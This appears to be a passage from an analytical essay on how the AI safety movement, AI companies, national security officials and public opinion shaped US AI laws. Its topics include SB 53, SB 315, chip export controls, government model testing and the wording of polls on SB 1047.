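When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, it compared the bill with both a worse alternative and no law. It praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and argued that without the law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. But in an August 2024 letter, Anthropic had called stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, essential. It had warned that transparency alone would let companies publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies that break their own commitments but creates no liability for catastrophes.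 After Newsom's veto of SB 1047, Anthropic may have settled for a bill that could pass.

In 2026 it went further and backed Illinois SB 315, which requires annual audits. Schweikert reports that the late amendments that addressed its concerns also clarified how auditors should protect confidential information. That August, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. All three companies faced the same chance that Massachusetts would act, so the expectation of state action alone can't explain why they disagreed.

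Anthropic's draft of a federal AI safety bill leaked in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), it would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than \$1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and saw business interests winning out over safety.

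Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company ultimately wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that when a company circulates a bill, the bill is what it is asking for. Mowshowitz is right that a draft can anchor the negotiations that follow. Cimino's account is also plausible. If it is correct, the draft was a strategic preference that asked for less than Anthropic would choose freely.

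Anthropic wrote in both 2024 and 2025 that federal rules would be better in principle and that it backed state rules because Congress was too slow, so the draft's override of some state laws is less of a reversal than it may seem. More awkwardly for the company, it proposed weaker federal powers than two members of Congress already had.

Sincere concern, whatever its origin, explains Anthropic's opposition to the ban on state laws better than accommodation does. Commercial interest or political caution better explains the leaked draft. There is no record, up to the leak, of advocates changing the company's position during a campaign. This is only weak evidence that they didn't, because most such conversations would have been private.

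### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's position changed more. ThePrint reported in August 2024 that OpenAI said SB 1047 created an uncertain legal environment and that regulation should come from the federal government. The company later lobbied against SB 53. In 2026 it endorsed SB 315, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

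The timing suggests that companies were accommodating state regulation. California and New York had already passed laws, and the law firm considered federal legislation unlikely in the near term. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Illinois legislators modelled their bill on those two laws at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted a single standard in practice. Uniform rules would save a company money even if it disliked them.

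But a desire for uniform rules doesn't explain why OpenAI accepted the audits, which neither of the other states required. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as a significant new obligation. OpenAI may have accepted them to gain a friendlier hearing, to help set the terms before a stricter state did, or because it had come to think they were worthwhile. Broockman could check his reading of the manufacturers' association against its private minutes, but nobody outside OpenAI has equivalent records.

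Google and Meta changed their positions less. Both sent Senator Wiener their concerns about SB 1047, and Meta warned that it would make California a worse place to develop AI. Neither joined Anthropic and OpenAI in endorsing SB 315. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents both companies, opposed it. Meta praised SB 53, but only after the legislature had passed it. Hacker and Pierson warn against treating such late acceptance as evidence of earlier support, because companies often accept a policy they can't reverse.

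The movement may still have influenced a company whose support is accommodation. If SB 53 led OpenAI to accept SB 315, whoever brought about SB 53 deserves some credit for OpenAI's support in Illinois. Hacker and Pierson call this policy feedback, in which a law changes what political actors want, or at least what they ask for. A study that began with the Illinois bill would miss this effect and treat OpenAI as an independent ally.

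### The charge of regulatory capture

In late 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from \$180,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to \$1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to Sacks with a blog post about the company's cooperation with the Trump administration. Such cooperation is better evidence against partisanship than against regulatory capture.

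A stronger reply, made in Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, is that the bill exempts start-ups and smaller companies. The record also does not support the claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible". Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after its last amendments, months after the bill's sponsors began work, and Clark criticised the RAISE Act.

In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, which Lansing quotes, Anthropic also warned investors that rules it supports could raise its compliance burden or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". This passes a version of Broockman's audience test, because Anthropic told investors much the same thing it told legislators. It is still weak evidence, since companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and no company would describe its safety advocacy there as a plan to hold back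 its rivals.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most detailed research on capture in AI policy. It defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By this definition, a company's influence is not capture if it produces a law that benefits the public.

In January and February 2024, the researchers conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. They chose people for their expertise, partly through referrals, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics or researchers, six with people from American civil society, and four with European or British policy experts. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry might exert influence, and asked which mattered most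 in AI policy and whether any were missing.

| Channel of industry influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information governments receive | 9 |
| The status of industry experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared capture would produce weak rules or none at all, the opposite of Sacks's worry. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it applied. One said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The other reasoned that AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully, which is no longer true. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

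These figures count expert opinions, so they measure the influence experts attribute, not effects on policy. Showing people a list probably also made them mention the items on it more often. The interviews took place before any of the state laws discussed here had passed, but later work points to industry pressure in the same direction. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes an analysis of 100 news stories from 2023 to 2025, which found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture. The dominant narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

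This evidence makes Sacks's account a poor description of the industry as a whole, though one company could still be seeking rules for commercial gain while most of the industry resists them.

### When a law copies what companies already do

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want such laws because their competitors would have to meet the same standard, while they themselves would avoid new compliance spending.

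Support for such a law reveals little about motives. Suppose that a company is equally likely to be committed to reducing catastrophic risk or indifferent to it. A committed company would endorse a law that copies its own practice 90% of the time, and an indifferent one 80% of the time. After an endorsement, the probability that the company is committed is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.8} \approx 53\%,$$

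hardly more than before. Now suppose that the law is expensive, so that a committed company would endorse it 60% of the time and an indifferent one only 10%. The same calculation gives 86%. (All these numbers are invented.) Even then, the endorsement is evidence of commitment, and the company may have been committed long before any advocate approached it about the bill.

When a practice becomes law, a company loses the freedom to abandon it. Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that competition might push developers to abandon such practices. The loss of that freedom could become serious if keeping a promise meant delaying a profitable model, but it was small in September 2025.

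SB 315 requires more, so supporting it is stronger evidence that a company cares about catastrophic risk. But the auditors check companies against the companies' own standards, the audit requirement starts in 2028, and fines are capped at \$3 million per violation. A company with more than \$500 million in revenue could accept these terms without caring much about the risk. Support for Massachusetts' four-monthly evaluations would be stronger evidence of concern.

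The ease of the endorsement also doesn't show where the practice came from. Anthropic developed its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, with help from ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that voluntary policies like this one set the agenda for regulation. If so, people in the movement may have shaped SB 53 two years before it passed, by helping to write the company policy that legislators later copied.

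## Why national security officials support the same measures

National security officials support several measures that the AI safety movement also wants, and they can do so without sharing its fears. They worry that advanced AI will strengthen China's armed forces, help hackers break into banks and power grids, or help a small group build a biological weapon. They also worry that a spy could copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are most of what anyone needs to run the model) and get almost for free what an American company had spent a fortune to make. And they want to examine new models before release, to prepare defences and to learn what their own agencies could do with them.

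Officials can favour chip controls and government testing for any of these reasons even if they dismiss the idea that AI could escape human control, so support from security agencies is weak evidence that advocates persuaded anyone. The evidence on both measures comes from AI policy itself, but much of it consists of recollections by former officials, who have a motive to present themselves as having been early and right.

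### Export controls on chips

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese supercomputing centres years before anyone proposed doing so because of AI. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese institutions, including the National University of Defense Technology, on its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology (Federal Register, 2015). The department's stated reason was that officials believed two supercomputers running on Intel chips were being used for "nuclear explosive activities", according to the notice quoted in Benton Institute's *US Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China*.

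In November 2018 the department asked the public how it should identify emerging technologies essential to national security. The request, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), covered 14 categories, including microprocessors and advanced computing, according to WorldECR (2018).

One of the replies came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University. CSET studies security and technology broadly, but Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, gave it \$97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost its whole budget, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET is therefore a borderline case, best treated as an ally that the movement funded.

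CSET at first advised against export controls on AI chips. Its director, Jason Matheny, told the Commerce Department in January 2019 that the chips were "not currently desirable points of export control", because China would respond by making its own and the United States would lose its leverage. He recommended controlling the machines that make the chips instead (Matheny 2019). A few firms in democratic countries produced nearly all of these machines, and a single set of the latest lithography equipment cost \$120 million, which made it hard to copy or steal. A year later, Flynn (2020) repeated this advice for CSET in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, but added that controls on chips might work if controls on the machines came first.

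Movement-funded researchers were making detailed proposals more than three years before the government acted, but they began by answering a question the government had asked. By then, others close to the movement were also writing on the subject, including Leung, Fischer and Dafoe in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019).

The decision came from the White House. A Carnegie Endowment history of Joe Biden's China strategy (2026), based partly on interviews with officials, traces it to the technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC). They set out their approach in an internal paper, which cabinet-level officials approved by the summer of 2021. A first plan was ready late that year, but settling how far to go took until October 2022. The Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted strict controls, while the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the trade representative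 wanted milder ones. Chipmakers lobbied hard against the plan.

Treasury officials objected that China would build its own chips if cut off, and that keeping it dependent gave America more influence. Matheny had made nearly the same objection in 2019. By the time the Treasury raised it, he was a senior White House technology official. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought the plan met Flynn's condition, since the final rule restricted chips and chipmaking equipment together.

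The official reasons for the rule were military. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between its commercial and military research. She listed uses of AI in military planning, radar, signals intelligence and electronic warfare, followed by surveillance and disinformation. She did not mention accidents or loss of control.

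Past failure also explains why the rule covered all of China instead of named military buyers. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* reports that shell companies kept obtaining Intel's chips for the National University of Defense Technology after the 2015 restriction. Matheny and Flynn had drawn a different lesson from the same restriction, after which China replaced Intel's processors with its own in another supercomputer and soon had the fastest machine in the world. Officials acted on both lessons, although the first favours a wider ban on chips and the second favours no ban until the equipment is under control.

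### Whether movement-funded research changed how officials saw the problem

Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) gives the strongest version of the rival account. It argues that the 2022 controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET, which it describes as aligned with effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that much of the AI safety movement grew out of.

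Three facts support this account. Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan all moved from CSET into White House technology posts under Biden. The NSC staff then drove the policy against resistance from other departments, so it mattered who worked there. Buchanan has also said much the same. In ChinaTalk's interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled a small group who arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI, when few others in government cared. He said "the theory was worked out long before", and that many of them had written about it in 2019 and 2020.

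But "directed" is too strong. CSET's published advice on chips pointed the other way, and the Pentagon had its own reason to act, since it feared that China's military was catching up. Lawfare notes that earlier administrations had acted against the Chinese companies ZTE, Huawei and SMIC. The timing also depended partly on events. One official told the Carnegie researchers that China's reaction to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan that August "enabled us to pull the trigger".

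The money is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because donors often choose people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner's own article concedes. Buchanan told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Without Open Philanthropy, he would probably still have thought computing power was important, though he might have had less time to write about it and fewer colleagues who agreed.

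By his account, technical results convinced him. In 2020 Dario Amodei and others then at OpenAI published research on "scaling laws", showing that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, and OpenAI's GPT-3 model confirmed the finding. These results look like a common cause, since they could have persuaded CSET's researchers and government officials separately. But they were not fully independent of the movement, because some of the people who produced them were close to it.

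Official reports don't provide a clean comparison either. Kendler cited the National Security Commission on AI, an independent body that advised Congress. MassPoint, a law firm, quotes the commission's recommendation to protect America's advantage in chipmaking equipment. But Matheny was one of the commissioners, so the recommendation doesn't clearly show that security experts reached CSET's conclusion by themselves.

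CSET's work most likely affected the timing and design of the restrictions. Chinese computing would probably have been restricted further without it, but perhaps later, and perhaps through rules aimed at named companies again. The actual rule set limits on any chip's speed and on how fast it could exchange data with other chips, and it took effect weeks before the release of ChatGPT made AI a mainstream concern. CSET's researchers did not get everything they would have wanted. Buchanan said that a more aggressive policy would have imposed a blanket ban on chipmaking equipment, CSET's top priority, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose firms also make it.

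Officials also shared only some of the movement's beliefs. Buchanan says the controls made sense without any assumption about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). According to the Carnegie history, however, Biden officials saw the controls as essential to winning the race to build it. Some of these officials may have come to expect such AI because of people in or near the movement, but they did not draw the movement's usual conclusion that a race to build it is dangerous in itself.

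### Government testing of frontier models

For testing, the movement's proposals came earlier relative to the government's, and the link between them is better documented. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, March 2021), by researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed the legal powers the American government could use to shape AI. One was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used that act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results and how they protected their weights.

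Listing a power two years before a president uses it proves little, but Matheny later gave more direct testimony. By October 2023 he was running the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon. That month he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. VentureBeat summarises reporting by Politico that RAND researchers were key influences on the order's requirements, and that RAND received more than \$15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Matheny had reason to impress his staff, so his claim needs discounting, but he made it in private and before the order came out, which makes it better evidence than a press release claiming credit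 afterwards.

The testing body that grew out of this period began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up to mirror similar institutes abroad, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This helps testers find out whether a model could help design a weapon, which is hard to learn from a version that refuses such requests.

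Security officials have their own reason to test AI models inside government. The government can't share what it knows about weapons with a company's testers, so only the government can check for certain dangers. CAISI can test models in classified settings (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Its director, Chris Fall, justified the agreements by citing the need to understand the "national security implications" of frontier AI (quoted in Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

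The CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, attributes the administration's new interest in testing to Anthropic's Mythos model and perhaps to the coming midterm elections. Even if both explanations are right about May 2026, the movement may also have played a role. Mythos gave officials a reason to test models, but they could sign agreements within weeks because a testing body already existed. If people in the movement helped create that body in 2023, they made the later decision easier, even if they persuaded no one in the Trump administration.

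### Where security officials and the movement part ways

Cases where security officials and the movement want different things are a better guide to what the officials would do on their own. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Neither Biden nor Trump imposed such a pause. It would have contradicted the goal that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced in September 2022 of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over rivals in advanced chips.

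Both sides say that a lead over China provides time. Many advocates want to use that time to make AI safe, while Buchanan wants the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use it to adopt the latest models before their adversaries do. He compares AI to the tank, which Britain and France introduced and Germany used to overrun France.

An administration can want to know how dangerous a model is and also refuse to let its maker limit how the government uses it. The sharpest dispute of 2026 was about the government's own use of AI. In February the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. By May, according to AI Law Wiki, the White House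 was considering an executive order to stop companies from interfering with the government's use of AI, just as CAISI was expanding its tests. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had been pushed out as CAISI's director after four days.

Support from security officials did not protect the chip controls from other interests either. In early 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep them. That year officials banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, then reversed the ban as the controls became leverage in trade talks (The Wire China, 2025). Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, attributes the softer approach to China's restrictions on exports of rare earths, minerals that American industry needs. Open Philanthropy, a funder within the movement, still paid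 for work on catching chip smugglers and other violators (Institute for Security and Technology, *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy*), but better enforcement is of little use if the president allows the sales.

On their own, security officials have delivered controls on a foreign rival and voluntary tests at home. Neither measure requires an American company to publish a safety plan, submit to an outside audit or hold back a dangerous model. California and Illinois imposed the first two requirements.

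### The autumn of 2026

Official language about AI changed quickly that autumn. On 14 September, Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

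Other causes fit the timing of the task force's announcement at least as well as advocacy does. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, and the midterm elections were a month away. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult public interest groups, consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Advocates will therefore have access on the same terms as several groups with different aims.

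The dialogue with China is closer to what the AI safety movement has asked for. In September the U.S. and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Security officials have wanted crisis channels since the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set them up to stop an accident from becoming a war. The Carnegie history describes the Biden administration's long effort to restore military contacts with China for the same reason, and notes that AI safety entered those discussions only late. The chip controls had made the discussions harder by adding to the 2022 crisis in relations. A channel for AI incidents therefore has an obvious origin in ordinary crisis management. Showing that advocates influenced it would require more specific evidence, such as a proposal of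 theirs that negotiators adopted and that the older military arrangements lacked.

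## Public opinion as a cause, a channel and a resource

Public opinion can help pass an AI law in three ways, and the AI safety movement deserves a different amount of credit in each. Legislators may follow voters who already want AI regulated, whether or not anyone campaigns. Advocates may change voters' minds, which makes opinion a channel for the movement's influence. Or advocates may make existing opinion count for more, by telling legislators about it or by raising the issue's salience (the weight voters give it when choosing a candidate), for instance through election spending.

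An invented calculation shows why making existing opinion count may matter most when a cause is already popular. Let $s$ be the share of voters who will choose a candidate because of AI policy, and $m$ the margin by which those voters favour regulation. Backing a bill then adds $s \times m$ to a legislator's lead. If $s$ is 2% and $m$ is 40 points, that is 0.8 points. Persuading more voters, so that the margin grows to 50, raises the gain only to 1 point. Raising $s$ to 5% raises it to 2 points without changing anybody's view of regulation. A legislator who wrongly believes that the margin is 10 points expects a gain of just 0.2, so an accurate poll would quadruple the expected reward. (All this assumes that the voters who care most about AI split like everyone else. If opponents care more, raising salience could backfire.)

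Some legislators cite polls as a reason to act. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who was promoting four AI bills in 2024, told KQED that protection from AI's risks was "polling at astronomical rates". Her bills that year included limits on digital replicas of dead people and on discrimination by automated systems. General support for AI regulation can therefore help measures that have little to do with the movement's priorities. Her remark is weak evidence that public opinion caused her to act, since politicians like to say they are following the public.

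### Whether policy follows opinion

The best-known study of the question found that average Americans had almost no influence on policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes covered by national surveys between 1981 and 2002. They estimated support for each change among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years. Bashir (2015) reprints their main results, in which a larger number means a stronger association with policy.

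| Whose preferences | Considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's model, the estimated effect of average citizens on policy falls to nearly zero once affluent citizens and interest groups are included. But average and affluent Americans mostly wanted the same things. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey errors that affected both groups. Bashir created artificial data with the same correlation, in which he knew each group's true effect. When he set the effect of average citizens at about 0.4, the estimate was still roughly zero in more than a fifth of his trials. He also found that the original model predicted almost as many policy changes when he swapped the two groups' coefficients.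 Gilens and Page published a reply to the simulation.

An obvious way round the problem is to look only at policies on which the groups disagree, as Gilens had done in earlier work. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this produces misleading results of its own. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog gave a simple illustration in the comments on Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*. Suppose that legislators weigh rich and poor equally, so that a policy's chance of passing is the average of the two groups' support:

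| Policy | Poor in favour | Rich in favour | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A researcher who keeps only B and C sees support among the poor rise from 30% to 70% while the chance of passing stays at 50%. The poor seem to have no influence, although by construction they have exactly as much as the rich. (The same two policies would make the rich look powerless too.)

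Enns concludes that the income groups' preferences are too similar for these data to separate their influence, and analyses the public as a whole instead. Moving from the least to the most favourable public opinion multiplies the odds of a policy's adoption by about 22. The same shift in support multiplies the odds by about 11 for business groups and 3 for mass-membership interest groups. The gap between the public and business is not statistically significant, and Enns grants that nobody can know whether the model is the true one. Gelman doubted that the political conclusion had changed much, because policies were still more likely to pass when the affluent liked them more than the poor did. Enns replied that this pattern was different from responsiveness and that nobody had yet explained it.

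The dispute is about income groups and federal policy a generation ago, but the same statistical problem arises with AI. Voters, advocates and Anthropic often want the same bill. Including all of them in one regression could attribute nearly all the influence to whichever is measured best. Comparing only the bills on which they disagree can make each of them appear to have no influence.

### Advocates with the public behind them

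*Useless Protest* (Giugni 2007) cites the sociologist Paul Burstein's argument that when researchers find a direct effect of protest on policy, it shrinks or disappears once they account for the public's preferences. As with company support, adjusting for public opinion is right only if opinion was already favourable before the campaign began.

For AI, public opinion complicates comparisons between states less than Burstein's argument suggests. Opinion can bias such a comparison only if it differs between the states, and about three-quarters of respondents supported regulating AI in both the California and the Massachusetts polls. How much people care about the issue could still differ a good deal, and polls of general support would not measure that.

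Rasmussen, Mäder and Reher (2018), in *With a Little Help from the People*, studied 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They took the issues from opinion surveys, used news coverage to identify what advocates wanted, and compared public opinion and advocates' positions with what governments did. Advocates were more successful when the public agreed with them, though the size of this advantage depended on how many advocates were lobbying on the issue. Public support made no difference to the success of some of the lobbyists whose influence people fear most. The study measured success as preference attainment, meaning that policy matched what an advocate wanted, which does not show that the advocate influenced the policy.

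A more pessimistic review, *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), covers articles in 68 journals from 2000 to 2020 that estimated the effects of both opinion and advocacy. The most common finding was that neither had an effect. The review adds that better measurement might reveal substantial effects, and that there was so little effort to generalise that nobody knows whether the results are typical. Garlick and colleagues found real effects of lobbying in the past decade's research, and credited better data and designs. The two reviews are compatible if many of the older studies were too crude to detect real effects.

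Giugni proposes that advocacy and opinion may each need the other. He compares three models of how a movement affects policy. In the direct-effect model, it succeeds by its own efforts. In the indirect-effect model, it first wins over the public or political allies, who then change policy. In the joint-effect model, it succeeds only when it mobilises at a time when the public, powerful allies or both are already favourable. A simple equation expresses the difference, with $M$ for the movement's activity, $O$ for favourable opinion and $Y$ for policy:

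$$Y = a + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 O + \beta_3 (M \times O).$$

The movement's effect is $\beta_1 + \beta_3 O$. There is a direct effect if $\beta_1$ is positive, and a joint effect if $\beta_3$ is positive, so that activity achieves more when opinion is favourable. Modelling an indirect effect requires a second equation, in which $M$ changes $O$ at a later date.

Giugni tested the models on the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements between 1975 and 1995, counting their protests and measuring policy mainly by government spending. The movements had little if any effect by themselves, and any effect they did have depended on protest, allies and favourable opinion occurring together. Giugni and Passy studied the same movements and years in *Social movements and policy change*. They also found that the joint-effect model fitted best, and they found no support for the idea that movements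 work by first changing opinion. The two analyses overlap too much to count as independent confirmation.

AI safety advocates mostly draft bills and meet legislators, and they seek rules for private companies, so evidence from protest counts and public spending applies to them only loosely. Giugni's account of what makes a movement's goals hard to achieve may apply better. He expected movements to struggle most when they threaten what the state regards as its core interests, or when foreign governments limit the state's choices. On this account, ecology was the easiest cause and peace the hardest, with nuclear power in between. AI safety probably belongs near nuclear power, since the laws are domestic but many officials regard leadership in AI as a national interest.

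If the joint-effect model is right, the movement and the public could each be a but-for cause of the same law. The model is hard to test on AI bills because opinion is favourable nearly everywhere, which leaves researchers almost no cases in which advocates lacked public support.

### What the public wants from AI laws

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Average agreement was well above the midpoint in every country, and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Agreement did not vary significantly with political ideology.

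People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so the researchers also asked them to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals. These varied randomly in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. People chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, a difference about four times as large as for either of the other features. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not AI systems that escape control or help someone build a biological weapon.

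In the Massachusetts poll of July 2026, most voters also wanted the state to lead on safety standards instead of waiting for other states or Washington, GBH reported. The same report quotes Beauclarine Thomas, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, saying that the choice was between "state action versus no action". Companies can draw on public support as easily as advocates can.

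Voters may tell a pollster that AI needs more regulation because they fear a catastrophe, but also because they fear losing their jobs, want chatbots kept away from children or object to a data centre next door. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk and none of the other concerns. A legislator could satisfy voters with those concerns by passing a different bill, so general support for regulation can't fully explain why a legislature chooses catastrophic risk as its subject. The influence of advocates is one possible explanation.

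Polls also tend to overstate how much people care. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reported that 86% of likely voters called AI safety rules an important priority for California, and 61% a very important one. People can easily call something a priority when the question mentions no competing priorities. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) relies on polls to make its case to politicians, yet its press release *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* described AI as "less salient as a political issue than other topics". The release also said that public discussion had centred on jobs, and that AIPI would direct attention to catastrophe and extinction.

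### How wording changed the polls on SB 1047

Rival campaigns polled Californians repeatedly in 2024 about SB 1047. The American Prospect identified the sponsors of two polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, paid for one by David Binder Research. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the other, which its pollster described in Rosenblatt (2024), *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. AIPI ran several polls of its own, beginning with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). After critics complained about its questions, it wrote a final poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI.

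| Poll (2024) | Sample | What the question described | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely voters | Safety tests to prevent catastrophes; no objections | 77% | – |
| AIPI, July | 1,000 Californians | Tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely voters | A new agency, fines on start-ups and lost jobs; no arguments in favour | 28% | 46% |
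| AIPI with Ball, September | 1,018 likely voters | Requirements and enforcement; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

Support varied by 49 points, more than opinion could plausibly have changed between May and September. The Chamber told respondents in its question that small start-ups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats". It told the Prospect that this came from the text of the bill. But the bill covered only developers that spent more than \$100 million on training a model, so few small start-ups risked a fine. In the preceding question, the Chamber had also told respondents that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years.

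The Binder question presented testing more favourably than a real debate would, because it listed financial collapse, a power cut and biological weapons as harms that testing might prevent and mentioned no drawbacks. The two polls that gave both sides' arguments found support of about 60%, and they are the best guide to what voters thought when they heard about the bill. AIPI agreed the wording of the September poll with Ball, so that result is especially hard to dismiss as the product of wording slanted by campaigners.

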